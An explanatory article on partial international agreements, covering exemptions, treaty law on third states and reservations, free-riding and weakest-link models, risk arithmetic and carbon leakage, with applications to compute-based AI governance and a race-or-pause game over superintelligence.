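# Partial international agreements: exemptions, absent states and the containment of shared risks

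## What partial agreements are and how exemptions differ

A partial agreement is an international restriction that does not bind every state able to cause the harm it addresses, or does not bind all of them equally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is partial in both ways. India never joined, so it did not violate the treaty when it tested nuclear weapons. The United States joined but kept its arsenal, because the treaty bans nuclear weapons for every party except the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

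The United States is a *party*, a state that has accepted the agreement. India is an *outside state*, one that has not, either by choice or because the members kept it out. The United States has an *exemption*, sometimes called a carve-out, which is a term of the agreement that frees a state, purpose, quantity or period from a restriction that otherwise applies. The two arsenals pose much the same danger to a city within missile range, but their legal positions differ. The other parties negotiated the exemption and could ask for something in return, such as a promise to pursue disarmament, whereas an outside state has no obligations to them under the agreement.

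Such gaps matter most where the risk is *shared*, meaning that the harm reaches states whether or not they caused it or joined the agreement. How much damage a gap does depends on how the harm arises. Ozone-depleting gases accumulate, so an agreement that stops nine-tenths of emissions removes most of the problem. With a *weakest-link risk*, one unrestrained actor is enough to cause the harm. An engineered pathogen, for example, could escape from a single laboratory, so a ban that covers nine-tenths of laboratories might achieve very little.

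### Four kinds of exemption

A *status exemption* applies to named states or a defined class of states, as with the five nuclear powers. A *purpose exemption* allows a particular use. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, may not make poison gas for war, but they may produce toxic chemicals for medicine or for testing gas masks. A *quantity exemption* covers anything below a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let developers train small AI models without approval or monitoring. A *grace period* exempts a party until a fixed date, as when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

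These exemptions put different burdens on an inspector. A status exemption leaves little to dispute because everyone knows which states hold it, but it may last indefinitely and other states may come to resent it. A purpose exemption raises questions of intent, because the same plant can often serve both permitted and forbidden uses. For a quantity exemption, the inspector has to measure amounts and watch for large projects split into parts that each fall within the limit. A grace period requires no judgment until it expires, when the party may ask for more time. Negotiators also combine exemption types. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave a ten-year grace period only to developing countries with low consumption per head.

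### What treaty law provides

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for joining treaties, leaving them and making reservations to them. It applies to written agreements between states under international law, so it does not cover the informal political understandings that governments often use to coordinate export controls. A state is a party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Many treaties require ratification as well as signature. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

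Under Article 34, the most important rule for partial agreements, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not party to it) without that state's consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* bases this rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. A third state takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly in writing, but the law presumes that it assents to a right unless it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, but custom usually grows out of widespread and settled practice, so it is unlikely to help against a new danger. Parties that want an outside state to change course must therefore persuade it, pay it, or put pressure on it.

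A state that joins a treaty may try to adjust the terms for itself by making a *reservation*. This is a unilateral statement, made on signing or joining, that excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. An exemption, by contrast, is written into the treaty by the parties together. The treaty may prohibit reservations or allow only specified ones, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but twelve months of silence normally counts as acceptance. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it, a reservation requires every party's acceptance.

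Reservations are also reciprocal. If state A uses a reservation to exclude a duty, state B is released from the same duty in its relations with A, while B and C still owe it to each other in full. This works well for obligations that divide into pairs, such as the treatment of each other's diplomats, but badly for a shared risk, because B cannot release a gas into the atmosphere that affects only A. The Montreal Protocol forbids all reservations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles. A state that wants special treatment under either treaty has to negotiate an exemption.

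A party may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. It must withdraw from the whole treaty, not just individual articles, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the party has no further duty to perform the treaty.

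Parties' obligations can also diverge without any state leaving the treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The others remain bound by the unamended text, so a state can be a party to a treaty without being subject to its latest restriction.

### Measuring containment

*Containment* here means reducing or delaying a shared risk compared with what would have happened without the agreement. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and conditions in the year before the treaty are often a poor substitute for it.

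Suppose ten states each emit 10 units of a pollutant, and a treaty obliges its parties to halve their emissions. Five states were going to halve theirs anyway, because they are replacing old coal plants with cheaper gas. Those five join and comply. Parties now emit 5 units each and the other states still emit 10, so the world total has dropped from 100 to 75. It would have dropped to 75 without the treaty too, so containment is zero. Now suppose a sixth state joins and halves its emissions, which would otherwise have stayed at 10. The total drops to 70. The six parties can truthfully report cuts of 30 units, but the treaty caused only 5 of those, all in the sixth state.

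States that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, and the difference may explain their behaviour better than the treaty does. Social scientists call this a selection problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised it against scholars who had inferred that enforcement matters little because states mostly keep their treaties without much of it. They gave the example of a school board member who attends fifteen orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut them. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestras may be playing easier pieces.

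States seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaty required little. Downs and colleagues proposed looking instead at a treaty's *depth*, which they defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They conceded that any estimate of this would be crude, and suggested approximating what states would have done by using either the situation when the treaty was signed or a projection of the earlier trend. In the ten-state example, using the situation at signing would wrongly attribute the whole switch from coal to gas to the treaty. Projecting the earlier trend would be more accurate, but only if the switch had already begun to show in the figures.

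Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined yearly records of up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. States that had made the commitment restricted payments in about 26 percent of those yearly observations, compared with about 76 percent for states that had not. But among the states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent roughly four years before signature, and over those four years von Stein could not statistically distinguish their behaviour from that of states already committed. After adjusting for unmeasured factors that might lead a government both to sign and to comply, such as a real attachment to liberal economic policy, she found that the commitment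 had little constraining effect.

The timing does not quite settle the matter, because the Fund encouraged members to lift their restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Some governments may have changed policy in order to qualify, so the commitment could have influenced them before it bound them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions, arguing that a treaty can both *screen* (admit the states already inclined to comply) and *constrain*. That seems logically right, but the size of each effect still has to be estimated treaty by treaty.

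Estimates of an agreement's effect can diverge widely, as they do for the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, Europe's first agreement to cut sulphur pollution. Its parties undertook to reduce sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent. InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, reports that all 21 parties met the target and that their combined emissions had fallen to less than half their 1980 level by 1993. It attributes these cuts to the protocol. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) also reports that emissions fell significantly in the ratifying countries, but it finds no discernible effect of the protocol itself after allowing for self-selection. *Do collective actions clear common air?*, which compares ratifiers with non-ratifiers among 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002, finds no significant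 effect from either Helsinki or the 1994 Oslo agreement that followed it.

Later work, with a more favourable result, compared the ratifiers with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries built to resemble them before the protocol. It estimated that the ratifiers' sulphur emissions were about a fifth lower after ten years. A perfect compliance record is therefore consistent with both no containment and a good deal of it, and which interpretation an analyst reaches depends on how they estimate what emissions would have been without the protocol.

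### Why computing power is a candidate for control

A restriction must also apply to something inspectors can find and count. For AI, the usual proposal is *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run models. In a *training run*, a developer passes data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Analysts measure a run's size in *FLOP*, the number of floating-point (arithmetic) operations it performs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Their proposal would leave developers alone below 10²² FLOP, about 400 times less.

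Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The common measure is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which allows chips of different makes to be added up. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate in training, sixteen would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and roughly twenty years to complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Five thousand would finish that run in a little over three weeks.

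The chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs more of them than any other company, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend prioritising the chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because such centres may be hard to detect. They add that concentrating compute in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Compute is particularly appealing for a partial agreement because the third-state rule prevents the parties from binding an outsider by treaty but does not require them to sell it chips.

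Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a training run as "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and warn that developers could spread one run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small facilities. Better algorithms also complicate any quantity exemption written in FLOP. Scher and colleagues note that models trained at a given scale become rapidly more capable over time, so a threshold fixed today will let through steadily stronger systems unless the parties keep lowering it.

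## Free-riding: how many states join on their own

A state outside an agreement on a shared risk still benefits from the members' restraint. Economists call this *free-riding*. Treaty law does not let the members bind such a state without its consent, and no higher authority can compel states to join or stay. The agreement therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no party gains by leaving it and no outside state gains by joining. Most models of how many states would join on those terms come from research on pollution.

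### A model of joining

Suppose there are N identical states. A state that restrains itself gives up c, and every state, including that one, gains b. Suppose also that b is smaller than c, but N times b is larger than c. A state that restrains itself then has a net loss of c − b, whatever the others do, yet every state would be better off if all of them restrained themselves than if none did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each player's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for every player than one they could have reached together.

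*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) adds a treaty to this dilemma in three stages. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whatever gives them the largest joint payoff, and Barrett assumes they keep their word. Finally, the outside states choose separately, and none restrains itself. If k members restrain themselves, each gains kb and loses c. Restraint therefore benefits them only if kb exceeds c, and a group too small to meet that condition will agree to do nothing.

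An agreement has *internal stability* if no member would do better by leaving, and *external stability* if no outside state would do better by joining. The only group that restrains itself and meets both conditions is the smallest one for which kb exceeds c.

Suppose there are 100 states, with c = 10 and b = 3. With three members, each would receive 9 at a cost of 10, so they would not contribute. With four, each would receive 12, a net gain of 2.

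| States in the agreement | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outside state gets | An outside state that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 | – | – |

A group of four states is stable. If one member left, the other three would give up too, and the leaver's net gain would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state would lose 10 by joining and get only 3 in extra benefit, so its net gain would fall from 12 to 5. Each member of any larger group would likewise do better by leaving, since the rest would carry on without it. With four members and 96 states outside, the total gain is 1,160. If all 100 restrained themselves, it would be 29,000, so the self-enforcing agreement achieves 4 percent of the possible gain.

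Every state would rather be one of the 96 that stay out than one of the four that join, but if only three had joined, a fourth would gain by joining them. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When the states are identical, the model does not determine which four join. Barrett shows, however, that if they decide in turn, the first 96 refuse and the last four join, because no other states are left to join in their place.

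### Fewer members when more is at stake

A higher b makes restraint more valuable to the world, but it also lets a smaller group cover its own costs, and no state outside that group has a reason to join. If b in the example were 0.11 instead of 3, the stable agreement would have 91 members, but universal restraint would be worth only 100 in total. In Barrett's own example, restraint costs a state 149 and gives every state 1. All 150 states join, and each has a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that states can sustain global cooperation without compulsion only when they have little to gain from it.

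Finus's (2004) survey of this literature, *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, describes how free-riding can weaken an agreement's terms as well as limit its membership. When benefits are high relative to costs, either few states join, or many join an agreement that requires barely more than they would have done anyway. A large number of parties is therefore not evidence of success, even before accounting for the selection problem.

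These findings do not depend on all-or-nothing choices. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already studied pollution cuts with two other models. In one, the number of members, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour are determined jointly. In the other, states face the same problem repeatedly and can renegotiate. He concluded from both that when many countries share the resource, agreements can achieve little more than no cooperation would.

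The number of members in the 1994 analysis was more disputed. Barrett found by numerical simulation that, when members set their cuts first and outsiders respond, a stable agreement could have anything from two members to every country, depending on the figures chosen. He did not rule out negative emissions. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a model of this kind algebraically and found that, with more than four countries, there is only one stable size, which is two, three or four members. Such studies had kept emissions from going below zero by using only figures for which that limit never mattered. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, objected to this approach. They applied the limit directly and recovered Barrett's key results, including his main conclusion. An agreement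 can therefore be large in theory, but a large agreement is not necessarily useful.

In another common version, each member chooses how much to cut, and its costs rise ever more steeply as it cuts more. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) shows that at most three states then join, however large the benefits and costs. As membership grows, each member cuts more on behalf of the others, so a state that leaves saves more. In suitable units, a member of a three-state agreement gets a payoff of 2 whether it stays or leaves. With four members, it gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving.

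Real treaties are often far larger than these models predict, which suggests that either the models or the treaties lack something. Harstad suggests that the treaties may lack full concern for other members' interests. His three-member limit assumes that members weigh each other's interests as heavily as their own. If they give each other's interests a weight of only w, the limit rises to 1 + 2/w, so a weight of one-tenth allows 21 members. Each of them cuts as much as a member of the three-state agreement would, but only a tenth of what would be best for the 21 together. Harstad argues that this fits the move from the Kyoto Protocol, under which 37 countries took on binding emission cuts, to the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined and which lets each set its own pledge. Two agreements are limited evidence for this claim, and Harstad himself says that the evidence on climate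 treaties in general is thin.

Laboratory evidence for the theory is also weak. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) reports an experiment designed to match the assumptions of Barrett's repeated model as closely as possible. It found very limited support for two of his predictions, one of which was that the number of cooperating players does not depend on the size of the group. The exact numbers in these models deserve little trust, but the incentive behind them, to rely on others' efforts, is much harder to dismiss.

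### Repeated play, payments and entry thresholds

States interact repeatedly, which should help them cooperate. All 100 could promise to restrain themselves for as long as every other state does. A state that broke the promise would get 297 instead of 290 in that period and nothing in every later period, so any patient government would keep it. Results of this kind, known as *folk theorems*, hold for any number of players.

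Barrett objects that the other 99 would not carry out the threat. Under the mildest punishment that works in his model, they stop restraining themselves for one period while the offender alone restrains itself to make amends. Each of them then gets 3, but could get 290 if they forgave the offender and all 100 resumed restraint. Diplomats can always reopen talks, so each government can foresee that the offender would be forgiven. The threat is believable only if the punishers do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving, which here means b must be at least Nb − c. With b = 3 and c = 10, this holds for at most four states, the same number as before.

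Barrett also concludes that deterring free-riders is the binding constraint on an agreement. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as it would outside the agreement, so a penalty severe and credible enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. In his view, Downs and colleagues conflated the two problems when they blamed shallow treaties on states' unwillingness to bear the burden of enforcement.

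Harstad thinks compliance may be harder to secure than participation. If a state refuses to join, the members know at once and can cut less, but if it joins and cheats, they go on contributing until they find out. Barrett leaves out this delay because he assumes that players observe every action and care almost as much about the future as the present. His view that participation is harder seems right for breaches that everyone can see, but it gets weaker the longer cheating can go undetected.

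Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* finds that side payments to states that join have, on their own, virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. In the example, the four existing members would gain 12 from a fifth member's restraint, and the fifth would need only 7 to make up for what it lost by joining. But all five would then net 25 between them, which is too little to give each state the 12 it could get by leaving.

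Payments can do more when states differ. A rich state that suffers badly from a harm may pay a poor one that is barely affected, and Harstad cites work in which large agreements between very unequal countries depend on such transfers. Differences alone do not help. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that varying how much countries suffer from a pollutant did not produce larger stable groups and could break up existing ones. Donors also face a free-rider problem, since each prefers that the others pay. Finus reported arrears of roughly 12 to 16 percent a year in the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries.

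Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. If the threshold in the example were 100, every state would be indispensable and would choose 290 over nothing. But if 99 ratified and one refused, the 99 could still get 287 each by going ahead without it. They would therefore amend the threshold, and the holdout knows this. A threshold of four would hold, because three states would have no reason to go ahead without a fourth. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their thresholds require. He suspects that the thresholds mainly help states to coordinate, by assuring early signatories that they will not be acting alone.

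Larger groups can be stable if governments think further ahead. In the example, a state that leaves a five-member group expects the other four to stay, but it might instead expect its departure to set off others. Harstad works through this for his own model, in which states can leave but never return, and finds that groups of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 are all stable. The same reasoning applied to the 100-state example makes every multiple of four stable, up to all 100. Each member of the full group would expect three more to follow if it left, so it would get 290 by staying and only 288 by leaving. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2002), in *International Environmental Agreements*, likewise found that foresight can support much larger agreements. The pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on what governments expect others to do next, but expecting departures to follow such an orderly pattern seems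 an unreliable basis for a treaty. Threats from outside the dilemma, such as trade penalties, change the payoffs instead.

### When restraint is not a sacrifice

Everything so far assumes that b is smaller than c. If a state's own share of the benefit exceeds its cost, it will restrain itself without a treaty. Barrett argues that rich countries were in this position with the ozone layer, because a ban on the gases that destroy it was worth so much more to them than it cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Negotiators still had to bring in poorer states and stop production from moving to them.

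A state's best choice can also depend on how many others hold back. Imagine two states that get 3 each if both hold back from a dangerous technology and 1 each if both pursue it. A state that holds back alone gets 0. If the state that pursues it alone gets 4, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, and each does better to pursue the technology whatever the other does. Now suppose the technology is so dangerous to whoever builds it that pursuing it alone brings only 2. Each state then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

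Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual pursuit, and fear alone can lead the players to mutual pursuit, which is worse. An agreement has to assure each party that the others are complying, but it does not have to make any party act against its own interest. With many states, there may be a tipping point in the number of members, beyond which the rest want to join.

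Barrett complains that some scholars dismiss free-riding by treating most international problems as coordination problems. He accepts that many are, but says the ones he is writing about are not. Whether a given problem is one of coordination or free-riding depends on how much of the harm from a state's own breach falls on that state.

### Racing or pausing on superintelligence

That question is central to proposals for a halt to *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Critics hold that each state will keep racing because racing benefits it whether or not its rival stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that this need not be so. The paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which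 in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

Their model has two states, each of which races or pauses. A state that gets to superintelligence first and keeps it under control receives 1. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost of C. A state that pauses and still wins never loses control. One that races is more likely to win but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. Writing s for a state's safety level (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), its expected payoff is

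P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety level. A pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, since one side wins even if both pause.

Two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, but 15 percent of those wins end in disaster. The paper's formulas imply that racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile when C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe victory, reaches about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only when C reaches about 8.9, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose and remains exposed to the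 rival's mistakes.

Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to reach. Doubling the paper's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

When states are unequal, the leader may pause while the state behind it keeps racing. Suppose one state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. It has little to gain from haste, so it will pause once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. The rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

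Human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as a safe victory is good, so leaders who accepted the 15 percent figure and the stakes would have a strong selfish reason to pause. If they thought a catastrophe would do little harm, C would fall below the threshold and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A lower estimate of the probability would also weaken the case for pausing. If racing brought the same gain in speed with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold for pausing alongside a paused rival would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8.

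One sceptical government is enough to undo the pause. Suppose two equal states face the same danger, but one government puts C at 1 and the other at 5. The first government races. The second would pause if its rival did, but it would need to put C at 8.9 to pause alone, so it races too. The paper assumes that both players know C and leaves differing beliefs to later work, which is a large omission given how widely opinions on AI risk vary.

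Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, polls of the American public, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks the same year. Signatures and polls show that researchers and the public are worried, but they do not measure how a head of government would weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival, which is what C stands for. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and claim only that the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume.

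The restriction to two players also matters. The authors defend it on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational. In their model, the race also ends with the first superintelligence, but a state that had lost might still build its own, and one uncontrolled system would be enough to harm everyone.

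## What states outside an agreement can undo

How much damage an outside state can do depends on how its actions combine with everyone else's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three ways individual efforts can combine to produce a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys no matter who provides it. The amount provided may be the sum of the efforts, as economists usually assume. It may instead equal the smallest effort, as when each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. Or it may equal the largest, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and only one has to succeed.

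The harm from pollution depends on the sum of every state's emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and each nuclear test in the open air adds fallout, so an absent state matters in proportion to what it emits. Barrett (2007) applied the same three categories to benefits that cross borders. A review of his book, *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little for their absence to spoil a climate agreement.

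Weakest-link problems give states very different incentives from those in the free-riding example. Suppose each of the 100 states still gives up 10 by restraining itself, but restraint now brings each of them 300 if all 100 take part and nothing otherwise. A state that drops out loses a net gain of 290, so none has a reason to free-ride. Hirshleifer likewise found that communities fall short of what they need by less under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort sets the outcome, than when efforts are added together. They fall short by most when only the largest effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory experiments with simplified versions of all three rules, which strongly confirmed these predictions.

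A single state with unusually high costs can still ruin the arrangement. If restraint costs it 400 instead of 10, it will stay out, and the other 99 will then have no reason to continue. They could bring it in by paying it a little over 100, or about 1 each. Side payments achieve very little in Barrett's additive model, but here a small one is enough to save the agreement.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the clearest real example. A country that had eliminated the disease could import it again from a neighbour, so no country could safely stop vaccinating until every country had eliminated it. Barrett (2004), in *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases*, points out that eradication therefore depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. He suggests that for polio this might be a single Nigerian state, Kano.

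An early World Health Organization programme against smallpox had little international funding. According to Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, transmission stopped in some 30 countries over seven years, but the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. The organisation began a more intensive programme in 1967. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $23 million a year, of which foreign donors paid about a third and the affected countries the rest. The United States recovers its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease.

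Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that in theory free-riding should not have threatened the eradication campaign. But some countries could not eliminate the disease by themselves, and raising money to help them was hard even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. The last countries with smallpox also did not always share the donors' priorities. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem for Ethiopia than the mild form of smallpox circulating there.

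A weakest-link agreement can succeed, but somebody has to find the weakest link and pay for its part. Smallpox was an easy case in one respect, because no country wanted the disease to keep circulating. A state that stays out of an arms or AI agreement usually expects to gain from the forbidden activity, and might ask for much more than the cost of a vaccination campaign to join.

### Counting the remaining risk

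An unrestrained state may be able to cause a catastrophe without being certain to. Suppose 100 such states each have a 1 percent chance of causing one, and that these chances are independent, so an accident in one state doesn't change the chance of an accident in another. The chance that all 100 avoid a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one state causes a catastrophe is about 63 percent.

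Suppose each of 100 states has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If an agreement removes the danger in 95 of them, the five outside it leave a risk of about 5 percent. That is a large improvement, even though any one of the five could still cause the catastrophe. But if each of the five has a 5 percent chance, the remaining risk is about 23 percent.

Membership counts can therefore mislead, because which states are missing can matter far more than how many. Suppose that five states carry a 5 percent chance each and the other 95 only 0.1 percent each, for a total of about 30 percent. An agreement that bound only the 95 safer states would lower the total to 23 percent, while one that bound only the five dangerous states would lower it to 9 percent.

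A partial agreement helps less as the danger from each outside state grows. If each of five outside states had a 50 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 97 percent, and hardly anything short of full membership would help. Risk also accumulates over time. Five states that each carry a 5 percent chance *per year* produce a risk of about 92 percent over a decade, so a partial agreement on a continuing danger may only delay the catastrophe.

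These calculations also assume that the agreement doesn't change how the outsiders behave. It might make them more dangerous by driving the forbidden activity towards them. If the 95 members each eliminated a 1 percent risk, the risk from each of the five outsiders would have to rise from 1 percent to about 18 percent to cancel the agreement's benefit.

### How restrictions push activity elsewhere

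*Leakage* occurs when restricting an activity in some states causes it to grow in states outside the agreement. Economists usually express it as a rate, the increase outside divided by the reduction inside. If the parties cut emissions by 100 tonnes and outside states emit 27 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 27 percent and global emissions fall by 73 tonnes. If the rate is above 100 percent, the agreement increases global emissions.

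*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) distinguishes several channels of leakage. The most familiar is competitiveness. A carbon price raises the cost of making steel in a regulated country, so its steelmakers lose customers to foreign rivals and, over time, may build new plants abroad. Another channel is energy prices. When regulated countries burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and outside states buy more, even if no factory moves.

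Leakage can also be negative. Regulated firms may develop cleaner technology that outside states adopt, which lowers those states' emissions.

### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was a natural place to look for leakage because it set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. The United States never ratified it. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) studied trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. For each flow of goods, they calculated the carbon dioxide emitted in producing the goods, including emissions from domestic suppliers, such as a power station supplying a steel mill.

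The raw figures suggested leakage. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, the carbon embodied in imports grew by about 28 percent where only the importer had a Kyoto target, 15 percent where both countries or neither had one, and about 1 percent where only the exporter did.

Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with the selection problem by adding a separate control for every country in every year. These controls absorb anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners alike, such as a recession or a greener government. They could then test whether trade changed more between countries with different obligations than between countries with the same ones. They estimated that commitment raised a country's carbon imports from an uncommitted country by about 8 percent, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3 percent. The effect was 8 to 24 percent in eight of the 12 industries, with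 basic metals and paper among the highest.

A second statistical method reduced the 8 percent estimate to 2 percent, which the authors regard as a lower bound. Leaving out China and the former communist countries reduced it to about 3 percent. The 8 percent also combines the effects of importers' and exporters' targets. When the authors estimated these separately, with weaker controls, a target for the importer raised its carbon imports by a statistically insignificant 2 percent. Most of the change came from committed exporters, which sold less and produced more cleanly. Cleaner production was the treaty's aim, so some of the 8 percent is probably not leakage. The figure also can't be converted into a leakage rate without an estimate of how much the protocol cut emissions at home.

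The same economists, Aichele and Felbermayr, attempted such an estimate a year later in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012). They found that Kyoto targets cut countries' domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not lower their *carbon footprints*. A country's carbon footprint is the emissions caused by what it consumes and invests, wherever those emissions occur. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

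To deal with selection, that study used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. The idea is that countries that like joining international institutions tend to do both, while the court does not affect emissions. This works only if the court's members were not changing in other ways that affected their emissions and trade. They may have been, since most of Europe had joined the court and accepted targets, and its trade with China was growing fast.

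### Estimates that find little leakage

Evidence from the European Union's emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit, is more reassuring. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* uses administrative data to estimate that regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of output and no sign that they outsourced production to unregulated firms or markets. They invested in cleaner equipment instead.

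Multinational companies should be the most likely to move emissions out of countries that restrict them, because they already have plants elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, therefore examined where 1,122 of them emitted carbon between 2007 and 2014. Chen and colleagues report that this research found no significant shift out of Europe, but Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, find that multinationals did move emissions and economic activity to poorer countries.

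Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of emissions trading around the world. Economic models predicted an average leakage rate of 27 percent, ranging from −8 to 90 percent. Pooled results from studies of observed outcomes showed no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, but such studies also found that firms directed investment away from regulated places. The shift in investment may be more worrying, because new plants take years to show up in trade figures.

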